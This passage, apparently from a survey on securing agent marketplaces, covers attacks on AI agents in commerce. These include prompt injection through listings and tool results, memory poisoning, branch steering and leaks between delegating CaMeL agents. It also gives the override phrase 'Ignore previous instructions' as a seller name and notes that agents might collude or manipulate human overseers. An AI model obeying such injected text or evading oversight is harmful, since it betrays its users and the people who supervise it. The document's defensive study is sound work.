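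Attackers can also influence what an agent authorises. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight high risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and carried out five attacks that together covered all eight threats. An attacker can alter the product listings, tool results or messages that the agent reads before signing, and the agent will then produce a valid mandate for a purchase its user never wanted, without the attacker having to forge a signature.

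Aviv and colleagues assume that developers implement AP2's cryptographic rules correctly, but the surrounding software may be less reliable. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 flaws in three platforms, 14 of them in AP2's reference code, which developers can use as a model for their own. For example, some of the software took payment details from untrusted sources, or checked a payment and recorded it in separate steps, so two simultaneous requests could both pass the check.

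Most of these attacks work whichever language model the agent runs, so a better model would not stop them. The evidence on AP2 comes mainly from analysing its code, though Louck also ran one attack from start to finish. Louck built a filter that sits between agents and platforms. Among attacks routed through it, the filter stopped those in four of five classes and only gave warnings for the fifth.

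### A supervised market

Somebody has to set the deposits, clear the batches and decide when to halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind want a market with entry standards, constant monitoring and overseers who can intervene. They are concerned about both fraud and artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task humans routinely do. They argue that such intelligence may first emerge from a network of specialised agents that buy one another's skills. No single developer would have tested the whole network, so they want the market's rules to help control it.

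To enter the market, an agent would need a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner, certification that it resists manipulation, and a way for authorised overseers to stop it. Agents would trade in a sandbox with monitored connections to the outside world, and people would approve consequential actions such as payments. Software would check for signs of collusion, such as circular transactions, and trained people from several independent bodies would investigate. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the number of transactions could overwhelm human reviewers, and that capable agents might manipulate the reviewers.

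Markets built to withstand attack use several layers of defence because each one is likely to fail sometimes. If three layers each miss a tenth of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three use the same language model, the attacks that fool one layer could fool the others too, and one in ten would still get through.

Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careless competitors may undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents can charge more, but buyers would have to be willing to pay for certification. The supervisor is another weak point, as with SAGA's Provider, because anyone who captures the market's controls can disable them or turn them against its members. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their proposed measures still need practical development.

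### Contracts without an intermediary

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an alternative to shared platforms. It argues that on such a platform, one company controls identities, rules and fees, and may be able to see everyone's business. The thesis for ARIA's research programme, *Scaling Trust* (2026), calls for tools that let agents make contracts directly, "at scale, and without intermediaries".

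ARIA wants to replace some of that company's functions with programmable cryptography and secure hardware. Programmable cryptography can prove a claim about data without revealing the data, or compute on encrypted data. Secure hardware isolates a program from the computer's owner and can prove to others which program it ran.

Suppose the pump firm will pay up to $15 a seal and a seller will accept as little as $11, but neither wants to reveal its limit. Their agents could send the limits to a program running inside secure hardware. The program would report a price of $13 and erase everything else. The agents would have to trust the hardware's maker, but not each other or a marketplace. The program would keep the limits secret, but either agent could still misstate its limit to get a better price.

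ARIA considers secure hardware practical today but says its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which is still too slow for many uses. It recommends hardware when little is at stake. For more valuable transactions, it recommends cryptography if the calculation is simple or the parties can tolerate the overhead.

ARIA separates coordination from the problems of making agents capable and faithful to their users. It holds that work on coordination can progress "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". This is plausible for protections that don't depend on an agent's judgement. A false signature fails verification and a spending limit holds whether the agent is malicious or confused. But an agent that misunderstands its user can still enter a secure contract for the wrong goods, and automatic enforcement may make the mistake harder to undo.

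Privacy also conflicts with oversight. ARIA worries that agents skilled in cryptography could collude against people. A supervisor might detect a price-fixing ring by comparing many transactions, but not if the agents had hidden the relevant details.

### Whether a market needs an operator

Code can replace an operator when a computer can resolve the question in dispute. A shared ledger could reserve $400 for each of a seller's orders and prevent the same money from being counted twice. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) sees a role for such blockchain tools, including registries such as ERC-8004, but rejects the idea that blockchain suits all of finance. Gong argues that a person or institution remains legally responsible for what an agent does, and that the aim should be to expand what agents can safely do within firm limits.

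Trades in physical goods are harder to check, because cryptography can show who signed a delivery report but not whether the box contained the right seals. ARIA is funding research into ways of verifying sensor readings and physical processes, but until these methods work, someone has to judge disputes, though it need not be whoever runs the market. The pump firm and the seller could choose an arbitrator when they make their contract, and other buyers and sellers could choose different ones.

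The case for an operator is stronger when a deal harms outsiders. A ring of sellers may fix prices while honouring every contract, so neither party to a deal has a breach to report. Detecting the ring requires information about many deals, and stopping it requires authority over the sellers. Direct contracts provide neither, but a regulator could have both without owning the marketplace.

Chugh and colleagues propose a compromise in which agents share basic rules and services covering identity, reliable messaging, limits on agents' actions and norms for each kind of task. A further layer would investigate misconduct and impose consequences. In one of their experiments, an agent often delayed a group meeting by making excuses, because nobody had specified how many participants the meeting needed or who could postpone it. A rule agreed in advance could prevent this without anyone supervising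 the conversation. But the enforcement layer would need an institution that participants accept.

ARIA plans to test agents under attack in a competition called the Arena. In its *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March, ARIA set aside £10 million to build and run the competition and planned to launch it in October. The organisers intend to score agents on both usefulness and security, and separate red teams will try to make these agents violate their security policies. The tentative prizes were £250,000 a quarter and £1 million a season.

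The Arena is not yet running. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page, it is now due to launch in early 2027, and an initial specification is available. ARIA is building the Arena as a physical site in the UK with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. Agents there will run small organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA will choose the challenges and set the overall rules, and it asked prospective builders how they would stop entrants from using multiple identities to manipulate the leaderboard. Any competition needs a referee, so ARIA's role doesn't undermine the case for direct contracts, but the results may not carry over to a market without a referee.

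## The case for limiting what an agent can do, whoever it meets

A gatekeeper, a voting group, an auctioneer or an arbitrator can protect the pump firm only if somebody outside the firm does that job properly. In an open system there may be nobody to do it, and the firm can be sure of controlling only its own agent. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first, because a hostile agent can easily fake a record of good behaviour. On this view, the firm should seek guarantees that hold whatever the other side sends and depend only on software the firm runs itself.

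### Permissions, memory and approval

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions it needs. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each task has its own list of the only tools the agent may use and the only data it may reach. To buy seals, the purchasing agent has to read the parts list, request quotes and pay a seller. It does not need the payroll or the customer database, and if it cannot open them, no stranger can talk it into leaking them. Ordinary software has to enforce the list, because an instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never open the payroll", is only more text, which a cleverly worded message may override.

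An agent's memory should also be limited. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. If the firm keeps a separate memory for each counterparty, a false note from one seller ("head office has approved prepayment") cannot affect dealings with the next, and no seller can get the agent to reveal a rival's price. But the agent then can't use one quote to bargain down another, unless the firm's software gives it a single checked figure, such as the lowest price so far.

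The firm can require a person's approval for consequential acts, such as signing a contract. Xiang and colleagues think this is unavoidable when the right action is ambiguous. For example, a coding agent may read advice to install a malicious package that looks relevant to its task, and people fall for such advice too. But people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, would let most read-only actions through, ask for a light confirmation of changes to the user's own files, and keep the strictest checks for acts such as bank transfers.

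### A $200 spending cap

Suppose the firm wants a trial batch from a seller it has never used. It gives the agent an account that blocks any payment that would take the total above $200, which is enough for 13 seals at $15 each. The firm then cannot lose more than $200 in payments, even if the seller's messages hijack the model, as long as the account adds up payments correctly and the agent has no other way to spend.

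Both assumptions take some care to meet. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a secure design for agents, points out that checking one payment at a time can let through several payments that together exceed the cap. The account therefore has to keep a running total, as with deposits and payment mandates. A cap per seller is not enough either, since a fraudster posing as 30 sellers could take 30 × $200 = $6,000, the firm's whole budget. The agent must also be unable to run up debts, for example by accepting a contract with a cancellation fee.

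Like a payment mandate, the cap does not stop the agent from buying the wrong thing, such as $195 worth of seals in the wrong size. The $200 cap is also too low for the agent to buy all 400 seals. The firm could raise it after a good trial batch, but a patient fraudster would ship 13 good seals first and cheat on the other 387.

### Fixed message formats

A firm can also restrict what reaches its agent. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, put a converter between an assistant and the outside agents it talks to. It works in three steps:

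1. A language model turns the incoming message into a form with fixed fields. For the pump firm, these might be material, diameter, unit price, quantity and delivery date.
2. An ordinary program checks each field. A price must be a number, a material must be on the list, and the program deletes anything that has no field.
3. The program replaces names with labels, so a seller called "Ignore previous instructions" reaches the agent as "seller_3".

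There is no field for "Order within the hour or lose your discount", so the purchasing agent never receives it. The raw message may still mislead the model that reads it in the first step, but that model's output has to pass the check. A second filter processes the user's data before the assistant receives it, and might reduce a home address to "the Paris area". This filter never reads the other side's messages, so an outsider cannot use them to influence it.

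Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the two filters on 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance. With GPT-5, the filters cut the success rate of manipulation attempts from 60% to 3%, and that of attempts to extract private data from 85% to 10%. Work quality mostly held steady or improved, though in travel planning Gemini 2.5 Pro covered about 87% of the required sub-goals with the filters and 90% without them.

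A seller with an empty warehouse can still lie on the form by entering 400 in the stock field. Useful remarks may also be lost, such as a warning that nitrile rubber will fail at the pump's operating temperature. A model created the forms by studying earlier harmless conversations, which yielded between 112 and 217 fields per domain. They therefore work well for things people have said before, such as offers and counter-offers, but poorly when one side of a negotiation proposes a kind of deal that nobody had listed.

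### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in 2025, lets an agent use free text but stops the text from changing what the agent sets out to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

- A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It receives no text from untrusted sources.
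- A quarantined model reads outside text and extracts values from it, such as a price. It has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and with who may read it.
- Policies, written as ordinary code, inspect the tags before each tool call and allow or refuse it.

Suppose the manager names three sellers, gives their bank accounts, and asks for 400 seals from the cheapest for no more than $6,000. The planning model might write a program that requests three quotes, has the quarantined model extract a price from each reply, picks the lowest, and pays that seller's listed account if the price is within the limit. One seller replies that its bank details have changed and that the buyer should forward the rival quotes. The reply has no effect, because the program pays only the listed account and has no step that forwards quotes, and the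 planning model never receives the request. If a badly written program took the account number from the reply, the number would carry a tag showing its origin, and a policy could refuse the payment.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but cannot add a branch. The guarantee requires an honest request from the user and an interpreter that works correctly, but does not require either model to resist manipulation.

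The seller can still quote $1 a seal, win the order and ship nothing, because choosing the lowest price was part of the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and these agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could not add steps to the plan, but when the plan included clicking a cookie notice, the attacker could disguise an advertisement as one.

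Fixing a plan in advance also achieves little if the plan is too permissive. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without its policies on a task that said to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, so an attacker who controlled the file could use every tool.

### The cost of planning before reading

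According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL originally completed 67% of the 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. *Trident* measured a lower rate with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also introduced ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks. In nearly all of them, part of the plan depends on something the agent has not yet read. In one, for example, the agent has to handle whatever a caterer requests by email.

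| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks on ReplanInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83–87% | 20–59% | 13–68% |
| CaMeL | 42–46% | 9–10% | 0% |
| Trident | 68–79% | 54–64% | 3–4% if the user approves every request, 0% if the user rejects those that show the attacker's action |

CaMeL's perfect security record on ReplanInject is less impressive because it seldom completed the task. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, a policy blocked a harmless action because the action depended on untrusted data. Garby and colleagues likewise found that turning on the policies roughly halved CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks, to 37.5%. AgentDojo probably understates the problem, because by Xiang and colleagues' count only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy.

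Better planning models recover some of the loss. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. But even a perfect planner cannot foresee every reply. If a seller asks how fast the shaft turns and the program has no step for answering questions, the purchase fails. For this reason, Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that fixed plans based on the user's request do not suit open conversation between agents.

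### Gaps and repairs

CaMeL was published without a proof that it tracks data soundly, and Garby and colleagues found leaks. For example, the interpreter tags a variable as secret when a secret affects its value, but only on the branch that the program takes. Suppose a flag starts as "true" and the program sets it to "false" only if the firm's budget is below $5,000. With a larger budget, the flag stays "true" and keeps its public tag, so the program may send it to a seller, who learns that the budget is at least $5,000. An outsider cannot write the program, so this matters only if the planning model happens to write such code.

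Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries tags that record its origin, and proved the language's security properties in Lean. The planner can explicitly accept an untrusted value where a task needs it. An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Recording a value's origin cannot prevent such attacks, because the user has asked the agent to trust the source.

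CaMeL's protection can also fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. Suppose the purchasing agent tells the firm's messaging agent to send the manager a summary of a quote, and includes the summary in the instruction. The messaging agent treats the whole instruction as its user's request, so the seller's words reach its planning model, which may add a step that the seller wanted. Peters-Gill and colleagues used this method to leak job applicants' details from a system of three CaMeL agents. They also proved that protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee the integrity of the whole system if agents can build instructions from untrusted text.

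Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL. The design covers hierarchies in which one agent directs another, and both agents must use the new channels. The pump firm can require this of its own agents but not of a seller's. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave exchanges between agents when neither directs the other as an open problem.

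CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and tests it against rules such as "no payment before the manager approves". If some path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and can revise the plan. CaMeLoT can also check liveness, meaning that something required eventually happens, such as the closing of every support ticket the agent opens. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

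Trident does not use a fixed plan. Its planner can query a separate model about outside text, but each query must have a limited set of possible answers. An answer with k possible values uses log₂ k bits, and signals such as "payment refused" can use a bit each. If the budgets total B bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᴮ courses of action, with the models' randomness and the user's decisions held fixed. For example, checking whether a message contains an invoice (two answers) and which of three known sellers sent it uses 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 bits, which allows at most six courses of action.

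The bound soon becomes loose, because the median ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for signals, and 24 bits allow almost 17 million courses of action. *Trident* itself attributes the measured protection to hiding text, enforcing policies and having users review actions. One of its example policies allows payments only to sellers on file, which helps little when the firm wants to buy from a new seller. Users received about one approval request per attacked run, and fewer than one request in ten showed the attacker's action, so a user who approved everything would usually be right.

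### Locked-down and general-purpose agents

Reid and colleagues see two opposite ways to deploy an agent among strangers. One is to lock the agent down with few tools, a narrow goal and fixed formats, like a shop's assistant that helps customers choose from a catalogue. Such an agent can do little damage even if it is fooled, but it is far less useful than a general assistant. A locked-down purchasing agent could collect quotes on a form and order a trial batch, while a member of staff handled the negotiation and the main order.

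The alternative is a general-purpose agent that voluntarily follows shared standards. It has to connect to services such as identity registries and reputation systems, find other agents that follow the same standards, and verify that they do. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, because several independent authorities operate side by side. This approach allows much more ambitious work, but it brings back the dependence on outsiders that locking down was meant to avoid. The services are still immature, and the agents they are supposed to verify may attack or capture them. Reid and colleagues therefore want these agents also to treat counterparties as untrusted and to have firm limits on what they can spend and how fast they can act.

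Neither design lets one firm prevent harm that arises across many agents. Chu notes that a combination of actions can be harmful even when each one is authorised. Suppose a rumour of a seal shortage leads 1,000 purchasing agents to spend their $6,000 budgets on the same morning. Each agent stays within its cap, but together they place $6 million of orders and may cause the shortage. Reid and colleagues describe how malicious instructions can also spread across agents. An attacker tampers with a popular online tool, agents at many organisations read its output, and some pass on the hidden instructions in summaries to their partners. A careful firm can quarantine what its own agent reads, but only the tool's registry can withdraw the tool for everyone.

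## Can one party be stopped from posing as many agents?

An agent can limit what any one stranger takes from it, but many safeguards for open systems depend on knowing how many separate parties are involved. The buying group of four firms can tolerate one traitor but not two. Many auctions treat each bidder as a separate party, so someone who bids under two names may pay less. A reputation score averages the opinions of customers who are supposed to be different people. If one party can pose as fifty, these safeguards fail even though their mathematics is correct.

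A system can have far more agents than people running them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had about 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026. The security firm Wiz traced them to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Running many agents can be legitimate. For example, the pump firm might want a separate agent for each supplier. The problem arises when a vote or a rating counts one person's 88 agents as 88 independent opinions.

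### Douceur's argument

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that preventing false identities in a large system is practically impossible without a trusted authority. An agent that wants to know whether two names belong to different parties can ask such an authority, run its own tests or rely on what others tell it.

In a test, two names have to do something together that one party could not do alone. For example, the pump firm's agent could send each seller a random number y and a short deadline to find x and z such that a hash of x, y and z ends in 30 zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes only one calculation. This approach has two weaknesses:

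- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the least powerful honest seller. A fraudster with 1,000 times that seller's computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in time and pass under 1,000 names.
- The agent has to test everyone at once. If it tests sellers one after another, a single computer can pass under any number of names.

A test of storage space can run continuously, because the agent can keep asking each seller for random excerpts of the data it told that seller to store. But the test data would fill most of an honest seller's disk.

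Relying on other sellers to vouch for new ones makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent accepts anyone whom three accepted sellers vouch for. A fraudster who gets three names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even a fraudster with a weak computer can get many names accepted if honest agents run their tests at different times. With 300 honest agents, the fraudster can pass under a different name with each group of three, and each group will vouch for the name it tested, which gives the fraudster 100 accepted names.

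One party could be stopped from posing as many agents only if all parties had nearly equal resources, everyone tested all names at the same time, and each name needed more vouchers than there are faulty parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems.

Douceur also warns that some systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. One storage network of the time identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on whoever allocated those addresses. A2A's agent cards similarly depend on domain registrars, but a registrar will sell one customer fifty domains. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack, but points out that he gives no method for ensuring that each party receives only one certificate.

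### Votes weighted by computing power or money

Bitcoin has no membership list, yet its participants agree on who owns what. It avoids Douceur's problem by measuring computing power instead of counting participants. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) proved in *Permissionless Consensus* that some substitute for counting is necessary. If names are free and unlimited, no protocol can guarantee agreement, even if only a tiny fraction of participants are dishonest, everyone is always online and messages arrive promptly.

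The proof compares three situations that some participants cannot tell apart. Suppose 100 agents must agree either to order or to wait, and if they all prefer the same option, they must choose it. In each situation, the agents see 99 names that favour ordering and 99 that favour waiting, and all of them appear to follow the protocol.

1. All 100 agents were told to order, but one is an attacker that has invented the 99 names in favour of waiting. The honest agents must order.
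2. The pump firm's agent wants to order and 98 other honest agents want to wait. The attacker has invented the remaining names. The pump firm's agent sees exactly what it saw in the first case, so it orders, and the other 98 have to do the same.
3. Everyone was told to wait, but the pump firm's agent is also dishonest and behaves as it did in the second case. The 98 honest agents must now wait. But they see exactly what they saw in the second case, when they had to order.

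No protocol can satisfy all three requirements, whatever cryptography it uses. The attacker's power has to depend on something scarce. In a proof-of-work system such as Bitcoin, the scarce resource is computing power, and in a proof-of-stake system it is cryptocurrency that participants have locked up. Someone who splits $1,000 of stake among ten names has ten votes worth $100 each, which adds no voting power.

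The largest share an attacker can hold without breaking the protocol depends on what information the protocol has about its participants and how reliable the network is. The table shows Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's limits for agreement on a single yes-or-no question.

| What the protocol knows | Example | Attackers' share if delays have a known limit | Attackers' share if long outages are possible |
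|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who is taking part | Bitcoin | Below 1/2, with high probability | No guarantee |
| A list of stakeholders, some of whom may be offline | Ouroboros | Below 1/2 | No guarantee |
| A list of stakeholders, with all honest ones online | Algorand | Below 1/2 | Below 1/3 |

The guarantees in the first two rows fail during long outages even if every participant is honest, because a participant that receives no messages cannot tell whether the others have left or their messages are late.

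Bitcoin's guarantee holds only with high probability because no deterministic protocol is guaranteed to finish when it has no information about who is taking part. This is true even if the attackers hold a tiny share and do nothing worse than delay messages or crash. The result resembles the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson.

Stake can also fail because someone who has sold all of theirs may have no reason to protect their old cryptographic keys. An attacker can buy these keys and use them to write a false history. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that ordinary signatures alone cannot prevent this. Keys that expire are one solution.

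### When a deposit deters an attacker

An attacker that exceeds the limit can break the system's guarantees but might lose its stake as a result. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) asked when a protocol can take an attacker's money without harming honest participants.

A system cannot stop an attacker from posing as many agents if the attacker controls at least half the resources and honest participants may go offline. The attacker can ignore everyone else, build its own record in private and publish it later. Newcomers then see two conflicting records and two groups, each of which says it never heard from the other. Any rule that punished the attacker would punish the honest group if their roles were reversed.

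If the network may suffer long outages, an attacker with a third of the resources can escape punishment. It can do this by telling two honest groups different things while they are out of contact, then selling its stake before they can compare what they were told.

Confiscating an attacker's stake can work if honest stakeholders stay online, messages arrive within a known time and the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the total stake. Budish and colleagues designed a protocol in which conflicting signed votes prove who cheated. Participants need time to exchange this proof, perhaps days or weeks, before the attacker can withdraw its stake. This helps explain why Ethereum makes people wait to withdraw theirs.

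A marketplace could use the same timing rule and hold a seller's deposit until buyers have had time to complain. But few kinds of market fraud leave such clear proof. A seller can write fifty glowing reviews of itself under fifty names without producing any contradictory signatures.

### Reviews in the ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents, is the largest test so far. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services, and its reputation registry stores reviews. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can review it except those of its owner and authorised operators. A planned third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not running during the period studied.

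For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May, along with the linked files, transaction fees and related payments. The data covered 173,473 agents and about 155,000 reviews.

A new account needs a little cryptocurrency before it can post a review, and the blockchain records who sent it. To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced each reviewer back to the first account that sent it money, then to that account's own first sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same original account, including across blockchains. They then removed the flagged reviewers' feedback to see what remained.

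| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewed agents left with no valid review | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
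| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 6,000 of the roughly 34,500 reviewed agents kept any valid review. The study calls an agent live if it has a valid file and a declared service, but that service may not work. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file, and 446 transactions created 48% of the registrations. Some bulk registration is innocent. For example, a platform called Nookplot appears to have registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts.

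Manipulating a score costs almost nothing. The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, and a review can contain almost any number. If an agent has n reviews averaging m, one more review with the value

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

Capping review scores at 100 would not help much. A seller with four reviews averaging 80 could reach 90 by adding four perfect ones, which would cost about a cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one. But little money was at stake, since the median agent on Base with payments the researchers could trace had received only $0.70. The study did not establish whether anyone had lost money because of a false score.

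The standard warns against averaging everyone's reviews and leaves users to choose which reviewers to trust. This is sensible for a firm that already knows some reviewers, but a firm that knows none still has to work out which reviewers are independent and which are one party posing as many.

### How the flagging could be wrong

Shared funding is only indirect evidence that one party controls several accounts. A cryptocurrency exchange may send the first money to the accounts of thousands of unrelated customers. The study ignored smart contracts as funders but does not mention excluding exchanges' ordinary accounts, so the method could flag those customers as one group. It could do the same to independent teams that a company funds from one account. An attacker could also escape detection by funding each account from a different source.

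The reviewers' behaviour suggests that much of the flagging is right. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews, nearly three-quarters of that chain's total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. The chain had only 76 reviewers, so its figures depend heavily on this group. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one of the accounts then stopped transacting. The main method ignored smart-contract funders, so it could miss groups like this.

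Coordinated reviews can lower agents' scores as well as raise them. Among agents that still had some valid reviews after the flagged ones were removed, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Many flagged accounts seem to have rated long lists of agents automatically, regardless of the agents' quality.

There are also reasons to doubt the reviews that do not depend on the flagging. At least 98.7% of reviews on each chain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents there typically use. Even if half the flagged reviewers were independent, the pump firm would have little reason to believe they had bought anything.

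Xiong and colleagues recommend that each review refer to a real payment or task and that the registry cap the influence of accounts that share a funder. Requiring payment would help, but a seller can buy from itself and get back its money minus fees. If a marketplace charged 2% on a $100 order, a fake review would cost $2, which is far more than a fraction of a cent but still affordable for a seller hoping to win a $6,000 order.

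### Reputation when names are cheap

A seller with a bad reputation can also start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a market in which members meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but members can change their names for free.

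With permanent names, members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. With disposable names, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so the market has to treat newcomers badly enough to make this unattractive. In the solution that the paper calls "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate while established members cheat them some of the time. If a fraction α of members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average gain per member per round is about

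1 − α/(2 − α)

With α = 0.1, this is 0.95, compared with 1 for full cooperation. The loss of 0.05 falls mainly on honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large market where a few members are malicious or make mistakes.

At the time, some eBay sellers shipped at once to established buyers but made new ones wait for their cheques to clear. The pump firm's $200 limit on trial orders has a similar effect. Both deter cheating only if the dues exceed what the cheater gains.

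The model assumes accurate histories, but someone with many names can also invent a history. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied which reputation scores can withstand this. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, regardless of whose they are or who is asking. According to Traupman, any symmetric system is vulnerable in theory. A fraudster can invent a copy of every member and duplicate every rating, so that the copy of the best-rated seller has the same score as the original.

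Scores that depend on who is asking, called asymmetric scores, can do better. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) credits Cheng and Friedman with showing that certain asymmetric scores are Sybil-proof. One approach measures how much trust can flow from the buyer to the seller. Suppose the pump firm trusts the brewery for up to $500, and the brewery trusts a fraudster for up to $100. However highly the fraudster's fifty names rate one another, none can obtain more than $100 of trust through the brewery. The firm also has to apply that limit to all fifty together, or each could take $100. A seller with no connection to the firm gets no trust, even if it is honest and has the best seals.

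### What the remedies cost

The main alternatives are to charge for names, require a deposit, give each person one credential, or link every agent to a verified principal.

| Remedy | Cost in money | Cost in privacy | Who may be excluded | How someone could still get extra names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Honest newcomers pay it too | Low | Those who cannot afford it | Pay again |
| Deposit | Money locked up | Low, unless there is a dispute | Those without spare cash | Lock up more money and later get it back |
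| Personhood credential | Checking each applicant | The issuer knows who applied | People who cannot prove who they are | Buy or rent other people's credentials |
| Verified principal | Checking and updating records | The registry can link agents to their owners | Informal traders and people who need anonymity | Use shell companies or paid stand-ins |

A fee that deters rich cheaters may exclude poor honest users. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, rich members care only a hundredth as much about each dollar as poor ones do. If members stay for ten rounds on average, a poor one can gain about 10 from taking part. Cheating once brings an extra gain of 1, so the fee would have to be more than 100 to deter the rich, and no poor member would pay that.

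Deposits are cheaper for honest participants but do less to discourage extra names. A fraudster who deposits $400 for each of fifty names puts down $20,000, but if the money is returned after a month and could otherwise have earned 6% a year, this costs the fraudster only $100. Deposits are better at punishing misconduct that someone can prove.

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a person who had not already received one, without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version in which an issuer gives each person one permanent pseudonym for a particular market. The applicant creates a new public key m and sends it to the issuer in a hidden form. The issuer checks the applicant's identity, confirms that this is their first request and signs the hidden key. In the best-known scheme, the applicant hides m by picking a random number r and sending m·rᵉ. The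 issuer raises this to a secret power d and returns mᵈ·r, which the applicant divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a key the issuer has never seen. All the arithmetic is modulo a large number, with e and d chosen so that (rᵉ)ᵈ = r.

The issuer knows who applied but not which pseudonym each applicant received, unless it can guess from the timing. Applicants can make guessing harder by waiting a random time before using the pseudonym. The scheme still relies on the issuer being honest, since it could sign extra keys for its friends.

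Such credentials suit reviews, where each person should count once and may not want a supplier to know who complained. They are less suitable for companies, because a firm with 500 employees could collect 500 credentials while a sole trader would have only one.

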